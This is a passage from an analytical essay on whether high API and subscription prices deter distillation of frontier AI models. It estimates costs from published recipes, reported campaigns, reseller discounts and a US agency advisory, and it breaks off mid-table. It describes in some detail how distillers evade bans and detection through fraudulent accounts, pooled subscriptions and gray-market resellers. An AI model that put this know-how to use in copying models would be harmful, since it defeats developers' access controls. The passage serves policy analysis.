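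Companies have also raised token rates when they thought customers would accept it. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at twice the API price of GPT-5.4, and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 at about 1.4 times the effective price of Opus 4.6. Both companies had also moved business customers from steep discounts to full API rates. Willison suspected in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that they had finally found products that businesses would pay full price for. Competition limits how much they can charge. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) describes how OpenAI's generous allowances repeatedly forced Anthropic to drop planned cuts to its own.

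### Protection against copying

No AI company appears to have said publicly that it set a price to deter distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have attributed their prices and allowances to computing costs, shortages, efficiency and demand from heavy users. When Anthropic complained about distillation in February 2026, it said that it didn't sell Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, for national security reasons, and that the copiers had gone through resellers. In the Fable 5 announcement, Anthropic described classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse, as its safeguard against people who might use the model for cyberattacks. It expected some of those people to try hard to get around the classifiers because they could make money from an attack. A high price would do little to deter people with that motive.

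Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to be quietly using high prices to keep out copiers. Both cut the rates for their best models in November 2026, and both sell flat plans that give heavy users tokens at far below list price. A company that relied on price for protection would avoid doing either.

Commentators have guessed at developers' motives. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thought that fear of distillation had probably led Google to stop showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models. His guess concerns what customers get for their money rather than the price itself. The blogger zeetwii, in *So you want to steal a model?*, argued that no price could discourage copying without also driving away customers.

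For these reasons, high prices are a de facto limit on access, whatever the company intended. Anthropic limits access by rule when it refuses to sell in China, but a $500 plan can exclude a student without anyone deciding to. The analyst Andy Thurai told TechTarget that the price of the $200 plan put it out of reach of many casual users, "leaving only the serious users". A rule can target people who want to copy a model, but a price excludes people by budget, and a company training a rival model may have a much larger budget than a student.

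### Why a company that fears copying still sells API access

Lambert had another objection to the idea that companies see copying as an extreme danger. If they did, he argued, they would stop selling API access and offer their models only through their own products, such as a chat app. Anthropic could have done this with its latest models but did not. Lambert conceded that competition, partly from cheap Chinese models, might push some companies to do so, but he expected no leading company to give up its API soon. So far he has been right about Anthropic, which put Fable 5 on its API in June and has since added two newer versions.

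Anthropic's choice shows that it expects to gain more from selling API access than it would lose to copying, though it could still expect to lose a great deal. Megalaa and colleagues put subscriptions at only about 10% of its revenue, so giving up the API and the business built on it would be very expensive. Copying could also harm other people. If a copied model without safeguards helped someone build a weapon, the victims would suffer most of the harm, and a company weighing only its own revenue would take too little account of them.

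Closing the API might not stop distillers either. Lambert pointed out that Anthropic had not said whether distillers used the API, the chat app or Claude Code, its programming tool. If they used the app or Claude Code, they could continue after the API closed.

His argument is stronger against the idea that companies use high prices to deter distillers. A price high enough to do that would also drive away many paying customers, so the company would lose some of the revenue it would lose by closing the API. The strategy would make sense only if distillers gave up at a lower price than ordinary customers did.

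## What distilling a premium model costs at list price

Whether distillers would give up at a lower price than ordinary customers depends on how large their bill is. The argument that high prices deter copying combines four claims:

1. Copying takes many of the teacher's outputs.
2. The distiller pays list price for each one.
3. The total is large beside what the distiller would gain or can spend.
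4. No cheaper teacher would do.

A high list price deters distillers only if they pay it, need the best teacher, and need more outputs than they can easily afford. A distiller that needs only a thousand outputs will spend little, and one that buys from a cheap reseller doesn't pay list price. This section assumes that distillers pay list price and need the best teacher, so whether the price can deter them depends on how many outputs they need and how easily they can afford them.

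### How many outputs copying takes

Some published distillation recipes use very few examples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions, mostly competition mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models answer each with its reasoning written out. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two open models could already answer, then chose 1,000 of the rest from across 50 subject areas, favouring questions on which Gemini had reasoned at length. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

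Before this training, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high school students. Afterwards it solved 15, while Gemini, its teacher, solved 18. The model reached 17 when the researchers inserted the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop reasoning. This required no further help from Gemini.

The choice of examples mattered a lot. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool produced a model that solved 11 problems. Training on all 59,000 produced one that solved 16, but the difference between that result and the result from the chosen 1,000 could easily be luck. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer every question before they chose the 1,000, so anyone who copied their method would buy 59 answers for each one they used.

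In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used even fewer examples. They started with tens of millions of mathematics problems, dropped those that a small model could solve, and kept only those that the best reasoning models they tried often got wrong, which left 817. They collected solutions from human experts and models, and selected the clearest and most carefully checked. Fine-tuning on these raised the same Qwen model's score on the AIME from 16.5% to 57.1%. Its starting score was lower than in *s1* because the two teams ran the test differently. Across ten tests, the fine-tuned model averaged 72.8%, against 58.3% for the same model trained on 114,000 less carefully chosen examples. Choosing problems first would also save a distiller money, because it would pay for the expensive teacher's solutions only to problems it had decided to use.

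Ye and colleagues repeated the training on an older Qwen model of the same size and design, whose original training data had been weaker in mathematics and code. After training on the same 817 examples, the older model scored only 10% on the AIME. They concluded that the examples had drawn out an ability the newer model already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which includes a later account of the s1 work, likewise describes reasoning ability as latent in the model before fine-tuning. On this view, a small set of examples can teach a model to reason at length and check its steps, but can't give it much knowledge.

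Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found the same limit earlier, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, most of which users had already posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general exam questions, the imitators improved little or got worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but got the facts wrong.

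Copying one narrow skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues generated about 6,000 examples of factual questions like those people look up on Wikipedia, and models trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that task. For broad copying, they thought a distiller would need a dataset nearly as large as a model's original training data. They also found that starting from a better model helped more than adding imitation data. Developers have since built much better starting models, and the examples in *s1* and *LIMO* contained long reasoning that ChatGPT's answers in 2023 lacked. These differences probably explain why a thousand examples could do so much more in 2025.

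Larger sets still help. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a training set and then scaled the best recipe up to 1.2 million examples. The student was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Its scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Before training | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
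| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH500 (easier mathematics) | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 problems (programming) | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 |

Most of the gain in mathematics and science came from the first 100,000 examples, while most of the gain in programming came from the other 1.1 million. The student model's score on a set of very hard specialist questions fell from 12.7% to 10.2% after training, so even 1.2 million examples did not supply expert knowledge.

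Guha and colleagues also found that collecting up to 16 answers to each question did not hurt the results. At 16 answers each, 1.2 million examples require about 75,000 questions. Removing wrong answers did not significantly improve the results, so a distiller following this recipe could use nearly all the answers it bought.

Companies that build competitive models work at around this scale. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts their fine-tuning sets on the order of a million prompts with high-quality answers. One example is Olmo 3, a family of models that Lambert helped build and that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *Olmo 3*. Its fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects, and Lambert thought a set ten times as large would be very reasonable.

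He also stresses that much work remains after this stage, including generating and filtering more data and a long course of reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of good answers.

A distiller whose own model is strong enough can transfer a style, a narrow skill or the habit of careful reasoning with a few thousand outputs or fewer. Making a model competitive across many kinds of task takes roughly a million.

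### What distillers collected from Claude

Anthropic has twice disclosed how much output it believes distillers took. In February 2026, it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. The second disclosure was a letter of 10 June to two US senators. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the letter accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic called it the largest known campaign of its kind against the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes what the operators were after.

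| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, handling of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Long programming tasks, use and coordination of tools |
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million | Software engineering, multi-step reasoning |

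These are Anthropic's own figures. The company says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were a minor experiment, probably by a small team, with a negligible effect on the company's next model. MiniMax collected nearly 90 times as many. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

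Each step an agent takes is a separate exchange, so one long programming task can take dozens, and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges amount to fewer than 13 million training examples. Anthropic hasn't published the average number of exchanges per task, but if it was 50, MiniMax collected 260,000 complete tasks and Alibaba's operators collected 576,000. These two campaigns, the largest, would then have produced sets similar in size to the fine-tuning sets that Lambert describes.

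### What the outputs would cost

The cost of buying outputs at list price is:

cost = *N* × *T* × *P* ÷ 1,000,000

*N* is the number of outputs, *T* the number of tokens in each and *P* the price per million output tokens. Anthropic disclosed only *N*, so outsiders have to guess *T*. In *LIMO*, models trained on the best examples wrote answers of about 5,000 tokens. The blogger zeetwii assumed 8,000 for Claude as a high estimate. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each exchange by Moonshot and MiniMax, for a combined total of 150 to 400 billion tokens.

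The table below gives the bill at three prices per million output tokens: $25, which zeetwii lists for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model when the company made its February disclosure; $40, the current rate for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra; and $600, the rate OpenAI set for o1-pro in 2025. Where only the number of outputs is known, the table assumes 10,000 tokens per output.

| Purchase | Tokens | At $25 | At $40 | At $600 |
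|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs | 10 million | $250 | $400 | $6,000 |
| 59,000 outputs, as in *s1* | 590 million | $14,750 | $23,600 | $354,000 |
| 1 million outputs | 10 billion | $250,000 | $400,000 | $6 million |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion | $500,000 | $800,000 | $12 million |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, low estimate | 150 billion | $3.75 million | $6 million | $90 million |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, high estimate | 400 billion | $10 million | $16 million | $240 million |

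Under Lambert's assumption about length, the Alibaba campaign would total 288 to 720 billion tokens. That would cost $7.2 million to $18 million at $25 per million tokens, and $173 million to $432 million at $600 per million.

zeetwii applied the same formula to the February campaigns at $25 and got $3.2 million in total: $30,000 for DeepSeek, $680,000 for Moonshot and $2.6 million for MiniMax. The gap between this total and Lambert's range comes almost entirely from the assumed length of an exchange.

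The estimated bills for the big campaigns are probably too high, because they charge every token at the output rate. Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens may include text that the distillers sent to Claude, and input typically costs a fifth as much as output. If half the tokens were input, the bill for 150 billion tokens at $25 per million would fall from $3.75 million to $2.25 million. Cached input would lower it further.

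The earlier example of an agent that fixes a program in 50 steps also suggests a lower cost. Because most of its tokens are cached input, the task costs $5.49 at Fable 5.2's prices, or 11 cents per exchange. At that rate, the 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax would cost about $1.8 million, well below the $6 million to $16 million in the table. Hidden reasoning could raise the bill, since Anthropic charges for reasoning that it doesn't return, but it would have to add several thousand tokens to every step to reach even the low estimate.

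### What distillers can spend

MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the Chinese developer of the GLM models, both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. According to their prospectuses, MiniMax spent about $189 million on research and development in 2024 and another $180 million in the first nine months of 2025, while Zhipu spent about 2.2 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million, in 2024.

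MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to between 130 and 325 billion tokens at Lambert's assumed lengths. Set against its 2024 research budget, that purchase would cost:

| Output price per million tokens | Cost | Share of MiniMax's 2024 research spending |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $3.3 million to $8.1 million | 2% to 4% |
| $40 | $5.2 million to $13 million | 3% to 7% |
| $600 | $78 million to $195 million | 41% to 103% |

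MiniMax could therefore have paid today's prices for the whole campaign without much strain. Zhipu, which neither of Anthropic's disclosures named, could have made the same purchase at $40 for 2% to 4% of its 2024 research spending. Alibaba is far larger than either company. But at o1-pro's price, the same purchase would have taken at least two-fifths of MiniMax's research budget, and all of it at the high estimate.

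Another comparison is the cost of training a model from scratch, though the published figures can be misleading. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. They also quote $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, a much larger model. By these figures, buying 150 billion tokens at $25 per million would cost more than training Olmo 3.

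But both figures cover the computing for the model's training and leave out most of the research costs, such as salaries and abandoned ideas. A distiller still has to train a capable model of its own, as the older Qwen model's poor result showed, but it saves the cost of discovering how to give that model the teacher's abilities. zeetwii put the cost of training a model like Claude from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* puts the cost of the most advanced models at billions, and quotes the complaint in Anthropic's letter that distillers copy American models "without incurring the training and R&D costs". Distillation saves only part of that cost, but even a small part of several hundred million dollars would cover any of the bills at $25 or $40.

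Chinese developers have a further reason to pay for tokens from a rival's API. Lambert points out that they can't buy as many advanced chips as they can afford, so tokens are one of the few ways they can turn spare money into more computing. Tokens also carry less financial risk than a large set of chips, since the developer pays only for what it uses.

High prices can make distillation unaffordable for a small university or non-profit group that works in the open, while a company with a nine-figure research budget can pay them. The Olmo team had neither the chips nor the money to produce its synthetic data, according to Lambert, and relied on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits. The stages after the model's basic training took nine of Olmo 3's 56 days of training and cost about $440,000 in chip time. Buying a 20-billion-token set at $40 per million tokens would have added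 $800,000.

### The price at which a distiller would stop

Let *V* be the most that a distiller would pay for the outputs it wants. It will buy them as long as the cost is below *V*:

*N* × *T* × *P* ÷ 1,000,000 < *V*

Rearranging this gives the break-even price, above which the distiller gives up:

*P*\* = 1,000,000 × *V* ÷ (*N* × *T*)

The more tokens the distiller needs, the lower the price that would stop it. Nobody outside the company knows *V*. Suppose it is $19 million, about a tenth of MiniMax's research spending in 2024. The break-even prices are:

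| What the distiller needs | Tokens | Break-even price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs | 10 million | $1.9 million |
| 1 million outputs | 10 billion | $1,900 |
| MiniMax's campaign, low estimate | 130 billion | $146 |
| MiniMax's campaign, high estimate | 325 billion | $58 |

Only a handful of customers would buy a model at the prices in the first two rows, so no realistic price protects abilities that a distiller can copy with a thousand or even a million outputs. The last row gives more support to the argument that high prices deter distillation. If MiniMax really needed 325 billion output tokens and would spend no more than a tenth of its research budget on them, a price only 45% above today's would have stopped the campaign.

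That case depends on the highest token estimate. At 11 cents per exchange, the figure for the 50-step programming task, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cost about $1.4 million. Anthropic would have to raise all its rates about 13-fold to bring the total to $19 million, making the output price around $530.

*V* also depends on how much distillation helps, and Anthropic and Lambert disagree about this. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of the accused companies depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. If so, the outputs are worth far more to them than $19 million, and only an extreme price would deter them. Lambert doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the abilities of Chinese models, and thinks it is becoming less important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. If he is right, *V* is smaller and a high price is more likely to deter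 distillation, but there is also less to gain from deterring it.

zeetwii went further and argued that a distiller would pay any price. The MiniMax figures count against this, since few companies would put 41% or more of their research budget into one rival's outputs. The size of the real campaigns doesn't settle the question either, because the distillers may not have paid list price. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that some Chinese users get Claude for 70% to 90% less.

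A distiller that finds the price too high can also buy fewer examples. At $600 per million output tokens and 10,000 tokens per output, the first 100,000 examples in a set like the one in *OpenThoughts* would cost $600,000, and the other 1.1 million would cost $6.6 million. The table of results suggests that a model trained on only the first 100,000 would have most of the gains in mathematics and science but only about a quarter of the gain in programming. A very high price might therefore slow the copying of programming ability, which three of the four accused companies sought on the largest scale. But the developer would also have to charge every other programmer who uses the model 15 times the current output rate.

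## What distillers pay in practice

Distillers can avoid paying list price by using flat monthly plans heavily or by buying tokens from resellers, some of whom get their supply from the same plans.

### What a flat plan is worth

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, bought every paid plan that OpenAI and Anthropic sold, ran long programming tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit, and calculated what the same tokens would have cost through the API. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* reports the results, published in June 2026. A $200 Claude plan gave about $8,000 of tokens a month at API prices, and a $200 ChatGPT plan gave about $14,000. The usual estimate before then was about $2,000.

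A Claude subscriber who uses the whole allowance therefore pays about a fortieth of list price. At that rate, Fable 5.2's output price falls from $40 per million tokens to $1, and the 50-step programming task from $5.49 to 14 cents. If an average exchange in the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns cost as much as an average step of that task, the two campaigns together would cost about $45,000, the price of 225 fully used $200 subscriptions for one month, instead of $1.8 million at list price. A distiller who wanted only Fable 5.2 would save less, because Max subscribers can spend only half of their weekly allowance on it.

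SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic breaks even on its top plan when a subscriber uses about 10% of the allowance. On that estimate, a distiller who used the whole allowance would pay $200 for usage that costs Anthropic about $2,000 to provide. SemiAnalysis put the break-even point for OpenAI's top plan at about 5.7%.

If Anthropic doubled its API rates and left its subscription plans alone, a distiller who uses subscriptions would pay the same as before. To raise that distiller's price per token, Anthropic would have to charge more for the plan or reduce its usage allowance.

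By October the order had reversed, and Megalaa and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that Anthropic's plans offered more than five times as much value as OpenAI's. They sent requests that used mostly one type of token, such as output or cached input, and recorded how far the plan's usage meter moved. OpenAI had just halved the allowance on its $200 plan, which explains part of the gap. It doubled its allowances at the end of October, which would have reduced the gap to about two and a half times if nothing else had changed.

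A plan's value also depends on the model and the kind of work, because plans don't charge for different types of token in the same proportions as the API. The October figures apply to long agent tasks, which mostly reread cached text. A distiller who wants single long answers could get a better or worse rate. The companies can change these rates without telling anyone.

Most subscribers use far less than their limits allow, but subscriptions are still a bargain on average. Megalaa and colleagues estimated that subscriptions bring in about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of the computing it uses to answer customers. By those figures, a dollar spent on a subscription buys about six times as much computing as a dollar spent on Anthropic's other products.

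Distillers probably don't get the full fortyfold discount, because they give up much of it when they spread requests across many accounts. In the Alibaba campaign, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges across about 25,000 accounts, or roughly 1,150 per account over 45 days. At 11 cents per exchange, each account used about $127 of tokens at list price. Two months of a $200 plan would have cost three times as much as the API, and two months of a $20 plan about a third as much. Under Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, each account would have used $290 to $720 of tokens at $25 per million, and even the $200 plans might have saved money.

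### Resellers and their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in China, but Chinese users can buy access from resellers known as transfer stations, which forward requests to the American company and return the answers. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian (2026) found that resellers usually charged 1 yuan, about 14 US cents, for $1 worth of tokens. She put the usual discount at 70% to 90% and the lowest prices at about 5% of the official rate. Uren's account of the discounts drew on her work.

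Most of the customers aren't trying to copy a model. Qian lists professors, students, hobbyists, individual developers, companies that use the models in their own work, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale. The market is older than the recent dispute about distillation. In *How to Use Banned US Models in China* (2025), she found sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, offering a month of Claude Pro through an unofficial website for about $9, when Anthropic charged $20. The most popular Claude seller had made more than 50,000 sales, and many buyers were computing students. Culpium's *AI Flash Boys, Pulling Wool, and China's Fight to Catch the US* describes transfer stations that advertise openly, including one that promises customers "no more worries about account bans".

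Some resellers get cheap tokens by collecting the free credit that Anthropic gives new API accounts, reselling other people's unused allowances, or exploiting discounts meant for companies and universities. Others split one $200 plan among several customers. Qian reports that some also use accounts bought with stolen credit cards, but she couldn't establish how many.

Dividing a plan can be profitable, based on SemiAnalysis's measurements. A reseller who pays $200 for a plan and sells all $8,000 of its tokens takes in $800 at 90% off and $400 at 95% off. These figures leave out the cost of replacing accounts that Anthropic closes, but they suggest that resellers could offer very large discounts without any other source of income.

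Qian thinks the lowest prices depend on such a source. A reseller can keep a copy of every request and answer, and several Chinese developers told her that the profit comes from selling these logs. Logs from programming agents would make good training data because they contain real tasks and answers that the user has checked. They would also include prompts, which Lambert says are now often the hardest part of a training set to obtain.

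If resellers sell logs, a distiller could train on Claude's outputs without sending Claude a request. The original customer would already have paid for the tokens, and the reseller could sell the same log many times. A higher official price might then increase the supply of training data by driving more ordinary users to resellers.

The evidence for log sales is thin. Qian says nobody has verified whether resellers collect logs systematically or who buys them. She did find several collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning from unclear sources on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of her report, warns that the report relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

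### What a reseller delivers

A reseller can send a customer's request to a cheaper model and label the answer as Claude's. This would reduce what a distiller gets for its money, and several researchers have tried to measure how often it happens.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 resellers that researchers had used for 187 academic papers. They tested three of them in depth, on eight models each. Their main test identifies a model by how it answers a fixed set of questions, and it was right 96% of the time on models whose identity they knew. In 11 of the 24 cases, it pointed to a different model from the one on sale. At two of the three resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

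But four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. Qian and others also cite a drop in the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical exam questions as evidence of swapping. It scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. But the identity test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, so something other than a swap may have caused the drop.

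In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked questions that the real models usually get right and cheaper ones often miss, then compared the answers with those from the official API. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. At one cheap reseller, the model sold as Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through Anthropic.

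Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether these resellers had swapped models or changed something else, such as the instructions sent with each request. They also left out services without an English interface, so their results may not apply to Chinese transfer stations. *KBF* (2026) tested resellers in a similar way and found that most of the mismatches involved expensive proprietary models, the ones a distiller would most want.

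Swapping would have to be very common to cancel the discount. If a reseller charges a fraction *p* of list price and a share *s* of its answers come from a weaker model, each genuine answer costs this fraction of list price:

*p* ÷ (1 − *s*)

At a 90% discount, a genuine answer costs 20% of list price if half of the answers are fake. The distiller saves money until the share of fake answers reaches the discount, here 90%. Fake answers would also weaken the training set unless the distiller found and removed them.

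A large buyer can cheaply check whether a reseller is supplying the model it claims to sell. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list, such as letters or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. A check of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents and usually caught a reseller that had replaced the model completely. However, a reseller that recognised the test could answer it with the genuine model, and changes to the model's settings could cause a false alarm.

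Resellers can also raise the bill by increasing the number of tokens. For one question that the official API counted as 36 input tokens, three of the resellers Wu and colleagues studied reported more than 4,400. The researchers confirmed that one of the three charged for the extra tokens.

Losing the cache is more expensive. Qian notes that resellers who often switch between accounts lose the stored text, so customers pay the full input rate for material that would otherwise cost almost nothing. Without any caching, the 50-step programming task would cost $59 at Fable 5.2's list prices instead of $5.49. Even at 90% off, the customer would pay $5.90, slightly more than Anthropic charges directly. A distiller collecting long programming tasks, as MiniMax and Alibaba's operators did, might save nothing with a reseller who often switches accounts.

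Caching saves little on single questions with long answers. The table recalculates the cost of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges on that basis, using Lambert's estimate of 130 to 325 billion tokens. The last column uses o1-pro's price.

| How the distiller buys | Share of list price | At $25 per million tokens | At $600 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| API at list price | 100% | $3.3 million to $8.1 million | $78 million to $195 million |
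| Reseller at 70% off | 30% | $980,000 to $2.4 million | $23 million to $59 million |
| Reseller at 90% off, half the answers fake | 20% | $650,000 to $1.6 million | $16 million to $39 million |
| Reseller at 90% off, all answers genuine | 10% | $325,000 to $810,000 | $7.8 million to $20 million |
| Fully used $200 plans | 2.5% | $81,000 to $203,000 | $2 million to $4.9 million |

At 90% off, even the $600 price would have taken 4% to 10% of MiniMax's 2024 research spending, compared with at least 40% at list price. The bottom-right figure assumes that a plan would include such an expensive model on the same terms as others. OpenAI set a partial precedent when it put o1 pro mode in its $200 plan three months before it began selling o1-pro by the token.

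### What the US agencies allege

The most detailed official account of how distillers buy access is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory published on 8 September 2026 by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". The table shows the more expensive models listed for each company and what the agencies say the company wanted.

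| Company | Period | Expensive models named | Purpose alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Training the R1 and V3 models; legal work, writing, agents |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 Pro | Training Kimi K3; software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image creation |
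| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Gemini 3 Pro | Training the M2 model; reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, GPT-5 Pro | Training the Step 4 model; coding, agents |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Reasoning |

According to the agencies, the companies kept their costs down by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. They also used transfer stations, cloud providers and services that sell many companies' models through one API. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the advisory singles out StepFun for pooling employees' accounts. It also describes companies systematically choosing between these routes by price. The agencies advise American AI companies to look for accounts with usage out of proportion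 to their subscriptions.

If the advisory is right, high prices did not stop distillers from using the most expensive models. GPT-5 Pro, which appears on the lists for both Moonshot and StepFun, cost $120 per million output tokens through the API, three times the current rate for Fable 5.2. But the advisory doesn't report how much of each model's output the companies took. A trial purchase of 1,000 GPT-5 Pro answers of 10,000 tokens each would have cost $1,200 at list price. The lists also include many cheap models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. Distillers were evidently interested in weaker models too, and price may have affected how much they bought of each.

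The agencies also make some important claims without publishing evidence. They say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they offer no direct evidence that the state directed them. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they don't estimate that cost. For the only DeepSeek campaign whose size Anthropic has published, zeetwii estimated it at just $30,000.

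The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and other models to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. So GPT-5's answers can't have helped to train the original R1, though DeepSeek could have used them for later versions.

None of the six companies replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

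### Could Fable 5 have helped train Kimi K3?

The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, one of the most expensive models on general sale helped to produce a rival within weeks of its release. In August, before the advisory came out, Lambert thought the timing made this unlikely. He also thought Fable 5 had probably had no impact on Z.AI's GLM-5.2.

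Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended it days later because of US export controls. According to Uren, the company announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls and that customers would get the model back. Moonshot had already released Kimi K3 when Lambert wrote, so it had a few days in June and at most several weeks after that to collect data, train on it and release the model.

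Moonshot could have collected more than four million exchanges in a week at the rate Alibaba's operators averaged during their campaign, which was 640,000 a day. The price would not have been much of an obstacle either, since Anthropic included Fable 5 in its paid plans until 19 July, except during the suspension.

Training would have taken longer, since Lambert says much work remains after supervised fine-tuning. The stages after basic training took nine days for Olmo 3, and K3 has almost 90 times as many parameters. Moonshot could have added some Fable 5 data late in training, but it is unlikely to account for much of K3's ability.

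Lambert and the agencies could both be right. Moonshot may have collected a lot of Fable 5 data and used some of it for K3 without making the model noticeably better. The agencies don't say when Moonshot collected the data or how they know it went into K3.

Lambert also argued that Chinese developers can't afford Fable as a teacher during reinforcement learning, when a model may need to grade a huge number of attempts. Whether they can afford it depends on how they buy it. Suppose a developer wanted 100 million grades of 1,000 output tokens each. The output would cost $5 million at Fable 5's rate of $50 per million tokens, $500,000 from a reseller at 90% off, and $125,000 on fully used plans. His other reason, that such grading is messy and wouldn't improve the student much, doesn't depend on price.

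## When price does constrain copying, and pricing designed to do so

High prices are most likely to stop distillers during reinforcement learning, the stage Lambert had in mind when he wrote that Chinese developers can't afford Fable as a teacher. In supervised fine-tuning, a distiller buys an answer once and can train on it many times. In reinforcement learning, the student model keeps making new attempts and each grade is useful only for the attempt it belongs to, so a distiller that uses a rival's model as the grader has to keep paying for new grades.

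### The bill for grading

If a developer has 100,000 tasks and its student tries each one ten times on each of ten passes through the set, the student makes 10 million attempts. If each attempt is 20,000 tokens long and the grader writes 2,000 tokens about it, including hidden reasoning, one grade costs 24 cents at today's rates for Fable 5.2. Of that, 16 cents pays for reading the attempt.

| | 10 million attempts | 100 million attempts |
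|---|---|---|
| Reading, at $8 per million | 200 billion tokens: $1.6 million | 2 trillion tokens: $16 million |
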